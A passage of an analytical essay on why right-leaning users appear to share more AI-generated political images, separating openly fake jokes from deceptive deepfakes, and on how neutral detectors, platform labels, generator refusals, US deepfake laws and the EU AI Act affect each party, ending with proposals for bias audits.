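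Profit could create a partisan gap if one side's audience is more lucrative. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on "ghost creators" who reach millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalized videos attacking Democrats. Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* describes a YouTube channel of mostly AI videos, some claiming to show companies leaving California. Much of this kind of spam has targeted the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

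But these videos imitate news and are meant to be taken seriously. If they account for part of the gap, that part comes from an unequal supply of deceptive videos, which is nearly the opposite of the humor explanation. Neither article counts similar videos attacking Republicans, so the partisan lean could also reflect where the reporters looked.

### Why the right might joke more

In DW's *Why does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?* (2025), Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy program MediaWise, calls Trump's AI posts "rage bait" meant to "own the libs" and says a large part of Trump's base already talks this way. An image that angers liberals then shows other conservatives whose side the poster is on, and it does this better when the reaction is angrier.

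In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (Schneier, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argues that people in general share things to show they are on the same team, and that truth is secondary or even irrelevant. The Conversation's essay gives one example from each party: a Trump supporter who posts AI videos of crying detainees, and a Democrat who shares Newsom's videos to show that they are in on the joke. Signaling loyalty can explain why people share obvious fakes, but it explains a partisan gap only if provocation wins more approval on the right. Mahadevan evidently thinks it does. Researchers could test this informed opinion fairly easily by asking people in each party what they think of someone who posts such an image.

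The right also had communities that were already making memes when image generators arrived. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) examines AI images on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. About 70% conveyed strong far-right views, often by parodying public figures or attacking progressive movements. The images included Pepe the Frog as a knight and an antisemitic imitation of a Disney-Pixar poster. The 70% figure is unsurprising for a board known for far-right politics. The study shows that people there took up the new tools, but it can't establish a partisan gap without a comparable count from a left-wing forum.

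Small producers can also reach a huge audience if a leader shares their work. In July 2025 Trump, who had 10.5 million followers on Truth Social, posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested, with the watermark of a TikTok account that had about 8,000 followers. Left-wing hobbyists had no comparable leader sharing their work at the time, so this part of the explanation overlaps with elite cues.

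Objections from artists might discourage the left from sharing AI-generated media. If the illustrators and writers who resent AI are mostly on the left, Democrats who post AI images annoy people on their own side, which Republicans don't have to worry about. The evidence is thin. Aftermath's *AI Political Videos Tell Us Too Much About The People Behind Them* criticizes politicians for using AI but doesn't show that such criticism changes what anyone posts. When Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, ran an AI ad in the city's 2025 mayoral race, his rival Zohran Mamdani mocked it by asking whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one, according to CJR's *Cuomo deepfaked himself*. That suggests using AI can be embarrassing among Democrats. But the Instagram memes that supported Democrats in 2024 used AI more than those that supported Republicans, which would be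 surprising if the left had a strong taboo against it.

### Do some people just want chaos?

*The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) offers a different account, based on personality. It defines the need for chaos as a wish to tear down the established order and start again, in the hope of gaining status. Eight surveys of 10,921 Americans in total measured this need by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." Most people scored low. Willingness to share hostile rumors about politicians rose by about 10 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in score.

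People who scored high on the need for chaos were more likely to say they shared a rumor to amuse their friends, and less likely to say they shared it because it was true. They seem likely to enjoy openly fake images. But they were willing to share rumors about both parties, including their own. The need for chaos could explain a partisan gap only if it were more common on the right, or if chaos-seekers found more material attacking the left. The survey results don't suggest that it is a right-wing trait. It was highest among Black men, who mostly vote Democratic, although white men reacted more aggressively than any other group when they felt their status was threatened.

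In *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,001 Americans in 2022, and 14% agreed that they shared political information even though they believed it might be false. The need for chaos was one of the two strongest predictors of this answer. Political identity did not predict it, and warmth toward the Democratic Party and warmth toward the Republican Party each correlated weakly with it (0.13).

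The correlations were much higher for warmth toward two far-right groups, QAnon (0.45) and the Proud Boys (0.42), and for getting news from Truth Social (0.41). These results could mean that people who knowingly share false information are concentrated on the far right rather than among conservatives in general. They could also come from respondents who agree with whatever a survey asks, since someone who reports liking both parties, QAnon and Vladimir Putin may not be answering carefully. The question was also about false information, so someone who posts a picture of Trump riding a lion would probably say no, because they don't think of the picture as information.

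PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* describes a study in which partisanship and ideology again did not reliably predict willingness to share conspiracy theories. This research may help identify which people spread hostile material for fun, but it doesn't explain why one side would have more of them.

### Democrats take up the style

Several prominent Democrats quickly copied openly fake content in 2025, which suggests that its appeal is not limited to conservative personalities or conservative culture. Newsom's team answered a Trump video mocking Democratic leaders with AI videos showing JD Vance as a cartoonish oaf. Newsom also posted a foefake attacking Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom during the government shutdown. Cuomo used realistic fakes to smear Mamdani and to show himself doing jobs around New York. Meanwhile, the White House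 posted depictions of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman.

Politicians seem able to adopt the style when it looks useful. Nobody has shown how many ordinary Democrats followed Newsom, and the main counts on X, from the summer of 2024 and April 2025, are too early to measure this. If the humor explanation is right and the left has adopted the style, a new count should find a smaller R.

Paid advertising shows no such convergence, as Republicans' share of AI ads grew during 2026. Many of those ads look like foefakes. In *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, Rahmanan (2026) describes an artificial Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat, taking leftover cake at a birthday party where nobody wants him. In a New York video from Bruce Blakeman's campaign, Governor Kathy Hochul and Mamdani garden while plotting to raise the cost of living. Rahmanan suggests that getting people to watch and share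 such ads may now matter as much as changing anyone's mind. But no one has sorted the 2026 ads into Wack and colleagues' four types, so we don't know how much of the 81% to 12% imbalance comes from ads like these.

### Does everyone get the joke?

People who defend openly fake content often move from "nobody could believe this" to "this does no harm". Both halves are doubtful.

Whether a fake is obvious depends on the viewer. In Barari and colleagues' deepfake experiment, some fakes were far easier to spot than others, and Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, told WashU that people are more likely to doubt a scandal that makes their own party look bad. The same picture could be an obvious joke to a Democrat and plausible to a Republican. Politicians also disagree about what is a spoof. 404 Media reported that New York's Democratic Party filed a complaint over Blakeman's use of AI, citing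 a state law that requires labels on "materially deceptive" content. The Democrats may have thought voters would be misled, or they may have wanted to make trouble for an opponent.

Jokes also depend on context that can disappear when people reshare them. A follower of a satirical account knows what to expect from it, but a stranger who sees a screenshot doesn't. In a report carried by Michigan Public, NPR added borders to one of the pro-Trump images to show readers it was AI-generated. Most people who share a picture won't do this. Mixing real and fake material makes the problem worse. Santa Clara University's *AI fuels a new wave of political lies* discusses an AI video in which Senator Chuck Schumer grins as he says "Every day gets better for us," which is a real quote. A viewer who looks up the quote might reasonably conclude that the video is real too.

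Viewers can also take offense at an image they know is fake. On April 13, 2026, Trump posted a picture of himself as a Jesus-like healer. Nobody thought it was a photograph, but it angered conservative Christians, including the commentator Megan Basham, who called it blasphemy. The post was later deleted, and Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* interprets the reaction as a sign that his supporters had begun to take his AI posts seriously.

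The best evidence that a deepfake can do damage even when viewers recognize it as fake comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. They ran an experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans saw a deepfake of Representative Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, sympathizing with the people who stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that participants found these videos much less believable than real ones, yet thought less of the politicians afterward. Fact-checks made participants doubt the videos even more but didn't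 restore the politicians' reputations.

The harm had largely faded by the end of the week, and it was greatest among people who had liked the politician to begin with, since opponents' ratings were already low. A foefake that circulates only among people who hate its target may therefore do little to the target's reputation. The videos were also realistic, not jokes, and showed someone saying implausible things. They were less believable on average, but some viewers may still have been fooled. Depicting the target as a cartoon villain might have a different effect, although the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even if people know that the ad is synthetic.

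### When jokes count as deception

Researchers who count every AI image as misinformation can get the size of a partisan gap wrong, and sometimes its direction. Suppose each side posts 10,000 images:

| | Right | Left | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly fake AI images | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| Deceptive AI images | 100 | 150 | 0.67 |
| All AI images | 700 | 350 | 2.0 |

The left posts more deceptive images in this example, but a reporter using the bottom row would write that the right shares twice as much "AI misinformation". If the right posted 200 deceptive images instead of 100, counting the jokes would exaggerate a real gap, raising R from 1.3 to 2.3.

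The overall ratio is a weighted average of the other two:

**R for all AI images = d × R for deceptive images + (1 − d) × R for openly fake images**

Here *d* is the fraction of the left's AI images that deceive. When *d* is small, the overall ratio depends almost entirely on openly fake images, such as jokes. Suppose *d* is 11.6%, the share of darkfakes in Wack and colleagues' sample, and the overall R is 1.6. The right could be sharing deceptive images at half the left's rate and openly fake ones at about 1.7 times the left's rate. Or it could be sharing deceptive images at three times the left's rate and openly fake ones at about 1.4 times. These situations would call for very different responses, but distinguishing them requires counting the two kinds of image separately.

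Counts based on Community Notes have a milder version of this problem. Users can write a note under a joke just to say that AI made it, and the joke then enters the data as a misleading post.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by accepting a poster's claim that something is a joke. The White House called its altered arrest photograph a meme. If coders accepted such claims for half of the right's 100 deceptive images in the table, the R for deception would drop from 0.67 to 0.33. Judging images by the poster's stated intent also gives every poster a reason to claim to be joking. A sounder method would be to show each image, without the poster's name, to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and ask whether the event really happened. Researchers could then call an image deceptive if, say, a fifth of either group answered yes, and repeat the test with the original caption to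 measure how much the joke depends on the caption.

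## What neutral rules on AI content do when behavior differs

A platform or legislature that decides whether a fake counts as a joke also decides whether the post keeps its audience or its author pays a fine, while a researcher's decision changes only a percentage. Nearly all current rules are neutral on their face, meaning they don't mention political side and apply to everyone in the same way. But if one side posts more AI images, these rules will affect that side more often, and its members may conclude that whoever wrote or enforces the rules is against them.

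"Neutral" has at least three meanings in these arguments. People may mean that a rule's wording is the same for everyone, that mistakes are equally common on both sides, or that the same share of each side's posts gets flagged. A rule can be neutral in all three ways only if the two sides behave alike.

### One detector, two complaints

The detector from the Canadian election study shows why. It caught 77.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images. After correcting for those errors, the estimated share of images on X that were AI-generated was about 11.5% for the right and 7.3% for the left. Suppose X used this detector to label images automatically, its error rates were the same for both sides, and each side posted 10,000 images.

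| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | 1,150 | 730 |
| AI images flagged | 896 | 569 |
| Authentic images | 8,850 | 9,270 |
| Authentic images flagged by mistake | 71 | 74 |
| All flags | 967 | 643 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 7.3% | 11.5% |

(The last row repeats the two AI rates in reverse order, which is a coincidence.)

The right gets 1.5 times as many labels even though every image went through the same detector with the same threshold, so unequal totals don't prove bias. With these AI rates, a platform could label the same share of each side's images only by treating the two sides differently.

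People on the left have a different complaint. When one of their images gets a label, the label is wrong about one time in nine, compared with one in fourteen on the right. Both sides post roughly the same number of authentic images and so get roughly the same number of false alarms, but the left posts fewer fakes, so it has fewer correct labels to set against them. In general,

**share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]**

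where *p* is the side's true AI rate, *s* is the share of fakes caught and *f* is the share of authentic images wrongly flagged. If *s* and *f* are the same for both sides, the side with the lower AI rate always gets the less reliable labels.

A platform could fix either complaint, but only by giving up equal error rates. To make the left's labels as reliable as the right's while catching the same share of AI images, it would have to cut the left's false-positive rate to about 0.5% and leave the right's at 0.8%. An authentic image from the right would then be about 1.65 times as likely to be wrongly labeled as one from the left. Equalizing the number of flags would require a larger departure from equal error rates. The platform could reduce the right's flags to 643 by missing half of its AI images, compared with 22% of the left's, or raise the left's to 967 by wrongly labeling nearly 400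 of its authentic images instead of 74.

Statisticians met the same conflict in criminal justice, where courts use scores to predict who will reoffend. Scores are calibrated if a given score implies the same probability of reoffending in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibrated scores can't have the same average in two groups with different base rates. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) shows that yes-or-no predictions can have equal error rates and be equally reliable across groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect.

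Better detectors would help with the left's complaint but not with the right's. A perfect detector would apply no false labels, and it would flag 1,150 images on the right and 730 on the left. The ratio of flags would rise slightly, from 1.5 to 1.6.

Penalties can widen the difference much further. Suppose X suspended any account that collected 15 flags in 100 images, and every account posted AI images at its side's average rate. About 5.8% of accounts on the right and 0.2% on the left would reach 15 flags by chance, a ratio of roughly 30 to 1. Real accounts vary far more than this, and a few post most of the AI images, so the actual ratio would probably be much smaller. Still, a ratio of suspensions, such as the 4.4 to 1 that Mosleh, Yang and colleagues found on Twitter, is a poor measure of how differently two groups behave.

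### What each kind of rule would flag

Changing the rule can reverse which side it affects more, even if neither version mentions party. In the earlier example, the right posts more openly fake AI images and the left posts more deceptive ones. A rule that labels all AI content applies to twice as many images from the right as from the left, while a rule against deceptive AI content applies to more images from the left.

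| Rule | What someone has to decide | Likely effect on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Label all AI content | Did AI make it? | More labels for the right on X, and many more for Republicans in advertising |
| Act only on deceptive content | Would viewers be fooled? | Unknown, because nobody has counted deceptive images by side |
| Exempt satire | Is it a joke? | Helps the side that posts more jokes, and anyone who can pass off a deception as one |
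| Block real people at the image generator | Does the request depict a real person? | Stops jokes and deceptions alike, mostly for people who use strict tools |
| Rely on Community Notes | Do raters who usually disagree find a note helpful? | More notes on Republicans' posts, if AI posts follow the pattern for all posts |

Labeling everything requires the least political judgment. YouTube comes close to this with a policy adopted in March 2024, which requires creators to disclose realistic scenes they made or altered with AI, but not clearly unrealistic ones. TikTok has a similar requirement and doesn't accept paid political ads. In 2024, Meta began adding an "AI info" label when an uploader discloses AI use or when Meta detects technical signals of it in the file. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube also have separate disclosure rules for political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political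 Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

These rules depend heavily on uploaders telling the truth, so if you count labels, a side that discloses more will look as if it posts more AI content. Some people label things they probably don't have to. Representative Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, shared a cartoon of herself as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging elections, and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label. Others use labels that few viewers will notice. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico with the words "AI Generated" in tiny type in a bottom corner.

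Unequal labeling may not hurt the right much. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, a label that mentioned only AI had no statistically detectable effect on sharing. That result is also a reason to doubt that labels do much good. The harm to the right would grow if platforms began showing labeled posts to fewer people.

Rules against deceptive content address the actual harm, but they require someone to judge what is deceptive. X's policy on synthetic media has prohibited material likely to deceive people and cause harm, with an exception for memes and satire unless they cause significant confusion about what is authentic. Reasonable moderators could disagree about a large share of the posts this policy covers, so any political leanings they have can affect the result. It is much harder for those leanings to affect the result when the only question is whether AI made a picture.

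The satire exception is the hardest part to apply. In June 2026 a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, released an ad in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico, wearing a dress, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring." The ad is plainly a spoof, but Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, found that it also misrepresents him, since he had said he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. A viewer can know that Talarico never sang the song and still be misled about his views. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for real content, and that the makers of fake ads are too often happy about it.

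If the humor explanation is right, exempting satire would narrow the gap in enforcement, since the right would have more exempt posts.

### Stopping images before anyone posts them

AI developers can act earlier, by refusing to make certain pictures. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred political campaigning and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's prohibited use policy has barred impersonating someone to deceive. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, went further before the 2024 election and blocked requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

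A ban on AI images of real people is simple to state and applies equally to flattering and hostile pictures. But it blocks the image of Trump riding a lion along with the fake arrest, because the software has to refuse a request before there is an image to caption. It also leaves no public record, since only the person who typed the request sees the refusal, whereas other people can see that a platform removed a post and argue about it.

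The policies have also failed to block some content from both parties. The picture of Trump with a walker that a Democratic strategist posted carried Google's watermark. In June 2026, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted what looked like a female version of Talarico, and Google's Gemini classified most or all of it as generated or edited with Google AI, Tuquero reports. Even if strict developers reliably blocked such requests, people could switch to a permissive tool. The burden would then fall on whichever side was slower to switch, and nobody has measured which side that is.

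Community Notes leaves the decision to raters instead of a company's staff. Requiring agreement between opposing raters makes the totals harder to attribute to one side's raters, but it doesn't make them equal, as the results for ordinary misleading posts show. The main drawbacks are that a note can arrive after most people have seen a post, and that a deception one side refuses to acknowledge may never get a note.

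### American law

By April 2026, 31 states had laws on deepfakes in political communication, according to a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia that KSL cites. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that 29 of the laws were in effect by August because courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Most require a disclosure. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate can sue over an unauthorized AI imitation much as a company can over its trademark, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

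The states with such laws include Texas, Utah and Mississippi as well as Colorado, Minnesota and Maryland. Both Republicans and Democrats have voted for these rules, which is evidence against the view that they are a way for one party to attack the other.

Timing limits what the laws can do. The Texas ban, which makes violations a misdemeanor, covers only the last 30 days before an election. Citizens for Sanity released its Talarico ads in June, and Tuquero found that they had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by June 22.

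California's two main statutes failed for different reasons. One, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez ruled against it in August 2025. He based the ruling on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ruling did not concern satire or political balance.

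The other statute, AB 2839, applied to the people who post. It covered realistic fakes of candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if the fakes were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received one could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez struck the law down for the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, partly because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he called viewpoint discrimination.

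Two pieces of campaign material from Texas show how a neutral law can burden one party more than the other. An ad for Crockett ended with an image of her surrounded by a large crowd, which Gemini identified as made with Google's AI. Her campaign didn't address whether that was true. The Republican committee's deepfake of Talarico showed him reading aloud posts that he really had written. A law like California's would probably have covered the Talarico video but not the image of Crockett, even though Talarico's words were real and the crowd may not have been. That would have burdened the Republicans. Such a law would affect both parties equally if they used AI for attack and flattery in the same proportions, but in 2026 most of the AI attack ads that drew attention came from Republicans.

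California's AB 2839 had an exemption for satire, so *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* oversimplifies when it attributes the failure of the California and Hawaii laws to their lack of one. AB 2839 let people post satire if they added a notice saying that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. For many videos, the required lettering would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." California's lawyers argued that the law didn't cover real parody anyway, since parody doesn't pretend to be authentic. But they had earlier conceded that a voter could have taken Christopher Kohls's AI parody of Kamala Harris as real, and Mendez noted that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for authentic ones.

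He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in acting. But he objected that milder measures were available, such as fact-checking through Community Notes, or a law limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote. California appealed in September 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers.

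A judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. The law penalized people who distributed deceptive media in reckless disregard of the "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, unless they added a prominent disclaimer. In the ruling, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the judge found that standard too vague. Officials would have to guess how much risk a post carried, and the judge thought their guesses could lead to enforcement that discriminates by viewpoint. This problem differs from AB 2839's. Hawaii's wording was even-handed, but it gave officials so much discretion that they might enforce it unevenly.

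Minnesota's ban has survived so far, although it covers even labeled deepfakes if they are made to injure a candidate or influence an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the ban while a lawsuit by Kohls and a Republican legislator continues, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The court decided only that the trial judge hadn't abused her discretion, so the ban's constitutionality is still undecided. In a separate case, X argued that Section 230 overrides the ban, but a judge held that X had no standing to make that claim because it hadn't shown it was likely to spread deepfakes with intent to affect an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

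None of these rulings depended on how many Republicans or Democrats a law would affect. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, a 2014 case about abortion clinics, the Supreme Court held that a neutral law doesn't become content-based just because it affects speech on some topics more than others. American courts look mainly at a law's wording and purpose, and they don't strike it down just because it affects one party more than the other.

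Federal officials have been more willing to treat unequal results as a warning sign. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into platform censorship came after years of complaints that moderators suspend more conservatives. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't cover what people may post, but it asks developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers. A developer would face little risk under the order if it refused all requests for realistic pictures of politicians, but it might face more if it refused mostly for politicians of one party.

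Congress has no general standard for AI in election ads. Axios reported in August that House Democrats planned to introduce one in 2027 if they won the chamber, and they have since won it. Democratic candidates are the usual targets of AI attack ads, and their campaigns make fewer of them. Republicans will surely point out that Democrats would be restricting something they have less use for, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

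### The European labeling duty

The European Union's AI Act, which has required labels on deepfakes since August 2, 2026, combines two of the approaches above. Companies that provide AI generators must put a machine-readable mark in all their generators' output, and people or organizations that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes. Companies whose generators were already on the market in August had until December 2 to add the marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

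In July the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on what counts as a deepfake. The content must closely resemble people, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The maker's intent doesn't matter. A video of a politician giving a speech qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't, and neither would Trump flying as Superman. A test like this would exclude most of the unrealistic images in Wack and colleagues' sample of American election deepfakes, and unrealistic images were more than three-quarters of that sample. It would leave out much of the material that may be driving the partisan gap in counts of AI images.

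Satire still needs a disclosure under the Act, but a lighter one that doesn't spoil the work. This applies only if the satire is evident to the people who see it. If that is unclear, or if the work also informs, the ordinary labeling duty applies. The Talarico song would be a difficult case because it is an obvious parody that also makes claims about his positions.

Under the Commission's test of appearance, a fake counts if it would seem authentic to one foreseeable part of its audience, even if the average viewer would not be fooled. The Commission gives children and people with little experience of AI as examples. The same reasoning might extend to partisans, so that a picture Democrats find absurd and Republicans find believable would need a full label, whoever posted it. That is a sensible way to handle disagreement about what is obvious, though it would shrink the lighter category considerably.

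### Conduct or choice?

Unequal outcomes under a neutral rule can reflect differences in conduct. If one side does more of what a rule prohibits, applying the rule evenly will affect that side more, and the only way to prevent this is to treat identical posts differently depending on who posted them. The Twitter suspension study makes a version of this argument about misinformation. The argument is stronger because the Trump group shared more low-quality news even when Republicans rated the quality.

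If a platform promised to flag the same number of posts from each side, it would also reward the conduct that the rule was meant to discourage. Once one side had reached its quota, its members could double their output of fakes without having any more posts flagged. The other side would gain nothing by posting fewer fakes, because moderators would still have to fill its quota.

Opponents of this view can accept all of this and still object to the choice of what to regulate. Legislators and platforms could have targeted any kind of political deception, but they chose AI. Talarico once said that the southern border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door. His critics often quoted only the part about the mat. Citizens for Sanity also left out the lock, in an AI video of him rolling out the mat for armed men. The quotations and the video mislead people in the same way, but only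 the video falls under rules on synthetic media. If one side mostly deceives people with AI and the other mostly with cropped quotations, a neutrally worded and accurately enforced rule on AI will still affect the first side more.

A neutral rule's effect on each side also depends on whom it protects. Most American deepfake laws protect candidates, so they would not have covered the White House's altered arrest photograph, which showed a private citizen. The American Prospect reports that opponents of the immigration agency have shared AI images presented as the faces of masked officers. AI makes up the features hidden by the mask, so someone could wrongly identify a stranger as an officer. A candidate law would not cover these images either. A law protecting everyone from false depictions would cover both the photograph and these images, and it would affect the two sides in different proportions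 than a candidate law would.

These arguments mostly don't conflict, because the first is about applying a rule and the second is about choosing one. The first seems right, since nobody has offered a good reason for a platform to excuse a fake because of its author's party. The second is stronger against broad rules than narrow ones. A general rule on AI content covers jokes, tributes and logos, and its partisan effect comes largely from material that harms no one. A ban on fake voting dates is much harder to call political. Voters of both parties need to know when the polls are open, and a Democratic consultant was behind the best-known American example, the robocall that imitated Joe Biden.

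The second argument can also be taken too far. Every rule affects some people more than others, and if that alone made a rule illegitimate, nobody could prohibit anything that one party did more often. Proponents of the argument need to show that a comparable harm from the other side went unregulated. The cropped quotation is a decent example, although legislators can reply that voters can look up a quotation more easily than they can trace a synthetic video, and that courts would never allow a general ban on misleading quotation.

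### Audits that could tell the difference

An audit can hold conduct constant to test whether a platform applies a rule evenly. Researchers would make pairs of fakes that differ only in the party of the politician shown, post them from new accounts with similar histories, and record which ones the platform labels or removes. The two fakes in each pair need to be about equally believable, which swapping the names doesn't guarantee, so a separate panel could rate them beforehand.

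Such audits need to be large. Suppose a platform labels 30% of fakes attacking one party and 35% of fakes attacking the other. Researchers would need about 1,400 posts per party to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Indicator's audit of AI labels used just over 500 posts. A test of that size, split evenly between the parties, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Posting thousands of convincing fakes of politicians before an election would be irresponsible, and illegal in some states, so platforms would have to run the test on posts that nobody else can see.

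Image generators are much easier to audit. A researcher can ask for "Donald Trump using a walker" and "Joe Biden using a walker" thousands of times, with different wording, and count the refusals without anyone having to publish anything.

The swap test wouldn't catch a detector that fails on the kind of picture one side tends to post, such as heavily edited memes. To find that problem, auditors need each side's error rates on real posts. They would draw random samples of flagged and unflagged images from each side and have people check them without seeing who posted them. If the false-positive rate were 1.6% for the right and 0.8% for the left, the difference would be serious for the people affected, but detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 authentic images from each side. The Canadian team's check used 1,057 in total. Auditors should report both the share of labels that are wrong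 and the share of authentic images labeled as AI, because the second can be the same for both sides while the first differs, as in the worked example.

Borderline cases need human judgment. A politically balanced panel that can't see authors' names can decide whether each disputed post is evident satire. If a platform exempted 80% of the left's disputed posts and 50% of the right's, while the panel would have exempted about 65% of each, the gap would suggest that the platform's moderators favored the left. But if the panel can act against a post only when members of both parties agree that it is deceptive, the posts they disagree about stay up, which favors whichever side has more deceptions of that kind.

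Checking enforcement for bias requires denominators, which platforms rarely publish. Knowing that a company labeled 40,000 political posts isn't enough to judge bias. Outsiders also need to know how many posts the company examined, how many people saw them and what happened to each type. Platforms don't know most users' party and probably shouldn't guess it, but they could give researchers anonymized counts for each account and let the researchers classify the accounts politically. Several teams could then classify the same accounts by different methods and see whether the result held.

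If swapped content gets the same treatment, error rates match and the balanced panel agrees with the moderators, any remaining difference in totals must come mostly from conduct. That would answer the charge of biased enforcement, but not the complaint about which conduct the rule covers. Legislators could examine that complaint by testing several draft rules on the same collection of posts or ads before adopting one. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI ads by mid-October 2026. Legislators could run those ads, and a matching sample of ads made without AI, through three drafts: one that covers only attacks, one that also covers flattering fakes, and one that covers misleading edits of any kind. The results would show how many ads from each party each draft would catch. A majority could use those numbers to pick the draft that hurts its opponents most. But campaign lawyers can make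 the same estimate privately, and publishing it would let everyone else see what the majority had chosen.
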